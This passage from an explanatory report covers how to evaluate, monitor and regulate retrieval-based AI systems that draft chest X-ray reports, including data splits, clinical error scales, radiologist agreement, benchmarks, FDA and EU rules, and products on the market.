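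A split by date is stricter than a random split because the database holds only reports that radiologists signed before the first test examination. With a random split, the system can retrieve reports written after the test patient's examination, such as descriptions of an implant that the hospital had not yet used at the time. MIMIC-CXR doesn't include real dates, so a hospital needs its own archive to split by date.

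Near-duplicates can remain after both splits. A patient may have two record numbers, and a database that stores images separately may include the side view from the test examination. A program can search for pairs of nearly identical images and pairs of reports that share long passages, and a person can check them.

Identical text does not prove a leak, because radiologists write the same stock report for many normal patients. Retrieving one of these reports for another normal patient is correct, so deleting every repeated report would make the retriever look worse than it is. It makes more sense to remove copies of the same examination, keep the stock reports, and give a separate score for patients whose exact report text is also in the database.

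The encoder and the generator may also have been trained on the test patients' data, especially if the test uses a public collection. If developers use the test patients' data to choose how many reports to retrieve or to set a gate's threshold, the score will overstate how well the system works on new patients. They need a third group of patients for those choices.

### Clinical error scales

F1 counts a missed pneumothorax and a missed old rib fracture as one error each. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues more generally that a single number can't separate clinically significant errors from harmless ones, because both may lower the score equally. It uses ReEvalMed, a benchmark with 200 report pairs that test whether a metric detects significant errors and 200 that test whether it tolerates harmless differences. A metric has to do well on both sets, since one that penalised every difference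 would pass the first.

Clinical error scales count errors by type instead. For GREEN, whose instructions appear in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), a language model compares the draft with the radiologist's report and sorts the errors into six categories:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- the wrong severity
- a comparison that the radiologist's report doesn't contain
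- a missing comparison with an earlier examination

It counts significant and insignificant errors separately. However, the instructions mistakenly tell the model to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, which would rule out the first two categories.

When testing retrieval, the tester should also record whether each false finding appears in the retrieved reports and whether each recommendation is still current. Errors in the sixth category shouldn't count against a system that never received an earlier X-ray.

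Radiologists disagree about these judgements. When two radiologists rated the risk of generated reports for *TransXplainRRG*, they chose the same category for 55% of the reports. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30. These figures imply that about 35% agreement would have occurred by chance, since kappa is (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). Weighted kappa, which gives less weight to near misses than to larger disagreements, was 0.45.

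Radiologists disagree most about whether an error is significant. In the *RadMatch* study, they agreed better on which errors existed than on which were significant. Two of four radiologists read each of 300 chest and abdomen CT reports containing errors the researchers had inserted. They logged 1,582 errors, or 2.6 per reading, and rated only 29% of them significant, although the researchers had intended every inserted error to be significant.

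Disagreement between radiologists limits how well any automatic metric can do. Researchers often measure a metric's agreement with radiologists by Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that the metric and the radiologist rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. If they agree on 80% of the pairs and there are no ties, tau is 0.6. That would be poor if two radiologists reached 0.9 with each other, but very good if they reached only 0.6.

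The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google's MedGemma-4B came first on one automatic score for findings and diagnoses, with 50.5%. A version of Harrison.Rad came first, with 73.0%, when a judge model did the scoring. Harrison.Rad's developer considers the second score more reliable but acknowledges that no current automatic method fully captures the quality of a report.

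The best final test for a hospital is probably to have two radiologists read a few hundred drafts beside the images, without knowing which condition produced each draft. They log every error and its significance, and a third radiologist settles disagreements. Eun Kyoung Hong, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. CheXbert F1 does not assess the accuracy of measurements or locations.

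### Public benchmarks

Developers can compare drafting systems on several public collections. *RadEval* (2025) uses the MIMIC-CXR test set, the public validation set of CheXpert Plus, and ReXGradient-160K, which has reports on 109,487 patients from 79 American sites. ReXGradient-160K is useful for checking whether a system works beyond one hospital. Liu and colleagues describe the ReXrank leaderboard, where a model can use one key image, the indication and the comparison text, and is scored on wording and clinical labels.

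Smaller collections test the metrics themselves:

| Collection | Contents | Source of the error labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 reports for 50 MIMIC-CXR examinations | Six radiologists |
| RadEvalX | 100 pairs of reports from IU X-Ray | Experts |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 CT reports | Four radiologists, two per report |
| ReXErr-v1, as used in *RadOT-Eval* | 2,708 reports with inserted errors and 2,708 without | A program |

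The first two sets are very small, and *RadOT-Eval* (2026) notes how little expert-labelled material exists. According to *RadRef* (2026), the 200 reports in ReXVal are real reports on other patients, not model output. The makers chose them because an automatic metric scored them as close to the right one. Radiologists then counted the errors in them, so the set shows what can go wrong when a retrieval system copies another patient's report that seems to fit.

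None of these benchmarks tests retrieval failure. They score a finished report and supply no case database, no mismatched or outdated cases, and no empty search results. A retrieval system could therefore top a leaderboard and still copy false findings when the search goes wrong. The closest substitutes are the false previous reports in MC-CXR, where the model outputs only a single label and not a report, and the three conditions used by Idoko and colleagues. They argue that researchers routinely test these systems when retrieval succeeds, although safety depends on what happens when it fails. They plan to release their test scripts once their paper is accepted.

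### Monitoring in use

A test before use covers one version of the system and one group of patients. Once the system is in use, the hospital needs to log every draft along with the retrieved cases, their ranks and similarity scores, the versions of the encoder, database, prompt and generator, and the report that the radiologist signed. Without the versions, nobody can reproduce an error discovered six months later.

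A shift in similarity scores can be a sign that the patients or the equipment have changed. If the average score for the closest past case has been 0.944 for months and drops to 0.92 in the week a new scanner arrives, the encoder is probably reacting to the scanner. A stable average does not prove that the system is safe, because in Idoko and colleagues' experiment the scores did not predict which drafts contained copied errors.

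Radiologists' edits are more direct evidence. Suppose radiologists normally delete a finding from 10% of drafts. With 1,000 drafts a week, chance moves that share by about one percentage point (the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.009), so a rise to 13% is worth investigating. With 100 drafts a week, chance moves it by about three points, so the same rise could easily be chance. The hospital should track deletions and additions separately, both for patients with abnormalities and for those without.

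A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking them. To find out which, the hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of the same X-rays without the draft.

Some changes call for a repeat of the original tests:

| Change | Likely fault | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder | Different cases for every patient, and thresholds that no longer fit | The retriever test, the thresholds and all seven conditions |
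| New cases in the database | A different mix of normal and abnormal reports | The retriever test, and drafts for patients whose retrieved cases changed |
| New generator or prompt | More copying, or a worse response to an empty result | All seven conditions |

Adding genuine, accurate reports to the database can still do harm. If a hospital adds its intensive-care reports and the share of normal reports falls from 60% to 50%, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen reports is abnormal rises from 78% to 88%. Idoko and colleagues therefore recommend treating the database as clinical infrastructure and paying attention to how many normal examinations it holds.

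### Rules in the United States

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images directly as a medical device. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes an expert who expects this to continue. The updated guidance may leave more room for software that summarises findings a radiologist has already written. That could help a system like the one in the Mayo Clinic study, but not one that drafts reports from the X-ray.

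The FDA has no finished policy for medical devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper with 26 questions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the document as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Covington (2026), the discussion paper grades risk by how strongly the software directs a user towards an action and by the consequences of a wrong output. HLTH's summary (2026) lists retrieval methods among the parts that can change a device's performance when modified.

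No published FDA rule appears to deal specifically with adding cases to a retrieval database. Generally, a change to a cleared device needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Adding cases doesn't change the model's weights but can change the drafts it writes, so a manufacturer can't assume the addition is exempt.

With a pre-approved change plan, the manufacturer of an AI device describes future updates in advance and can then make them without a new application for each, though changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans. A plan includes performance requirements, and the device has to remain safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of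 AI-Enabled Devices*).

A plan for a case database might specify which hospitals may supply reports, what minimum share of examinations must be normal, which tests to run after each addition, what scores the system must reach, and how to restore the previous version. Adding more chest X-rays from the same hospital would easily fit within the plan, but adding CT reports would probably be a new use. The FDA evidently prefers such plans to exemptions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency pointed the company Harrison.ai to them when it refused to exempt some radiology software from review.

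### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four risk classes. An independent company, called a notified body, must assess any device above the lowest class before it goes on sale. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, says the current rules leave virtually no medical software in the lowest class, so a drafting system will almost certainly need this assessment.

The notified body may also have to review new cases in the database, depending on how it classifies the change. The EU currently has no common system of pre-approved change plans, but the European Commission proposed one in December 2025. Notified bodies would divide changes into those that need approval, those that need only advance notice, and those that need neither, and could agree a change plan with the manufacturer. A European Parliament committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's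 *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but it is not yet law. Even if it becomes law, Baker McKenzie (2025) expects a delay because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

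### Products on the market

Palmer reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any product that drafts a report directly from an image. American practices were already using such tools, but in research studies approved by ethics boards. Cognita and Aidoc had received a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a developer closer contact with the agency but does not permit it to sell the product. Aidoc's designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays.

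Harrison.ai announced the same designation in late November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), and said its software was still limited to investigational use. By its count, 16% of breakthrough devices have reached the market. The company reports that drafts cut reading time by 49% in a pilot study and contained 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists missed without help. Neither figure covers false findings. The software uses the patient's own earlier images and reports, and the company doesn't mention similar cases from other patients.

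HOPPR's Presto, a different kind of product available to American practices, takes findings from other AI models the practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

Other regulators have gone further. On November 12, a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced that its a2z-Drafter had EU certification to detect 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and to draft reports. South Korea approved Soombit.ai's AIRead-CXR by April (The Biotech Review, *Beyond the Headline*) and Deepnoid's M4CXR in June (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*), both of which draft chest X-ray reports. A model called M4CXR, which didn't use a case database, scored just below RA-RRG in Park and colleagues' comparison.

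Approval hasn't settled where doctors should use these tools. Twenty Korean chest radiologists tried AIRead-CXR and a similar product on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals, in six settings including emergency rooms and intensive care. According to jryoungw's summary of their society's position statement, in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, they reached a positive consensus only for health screening. For screening, they judged the drafts reliable, and appropriate for hospitals where a radiologist validates every report.
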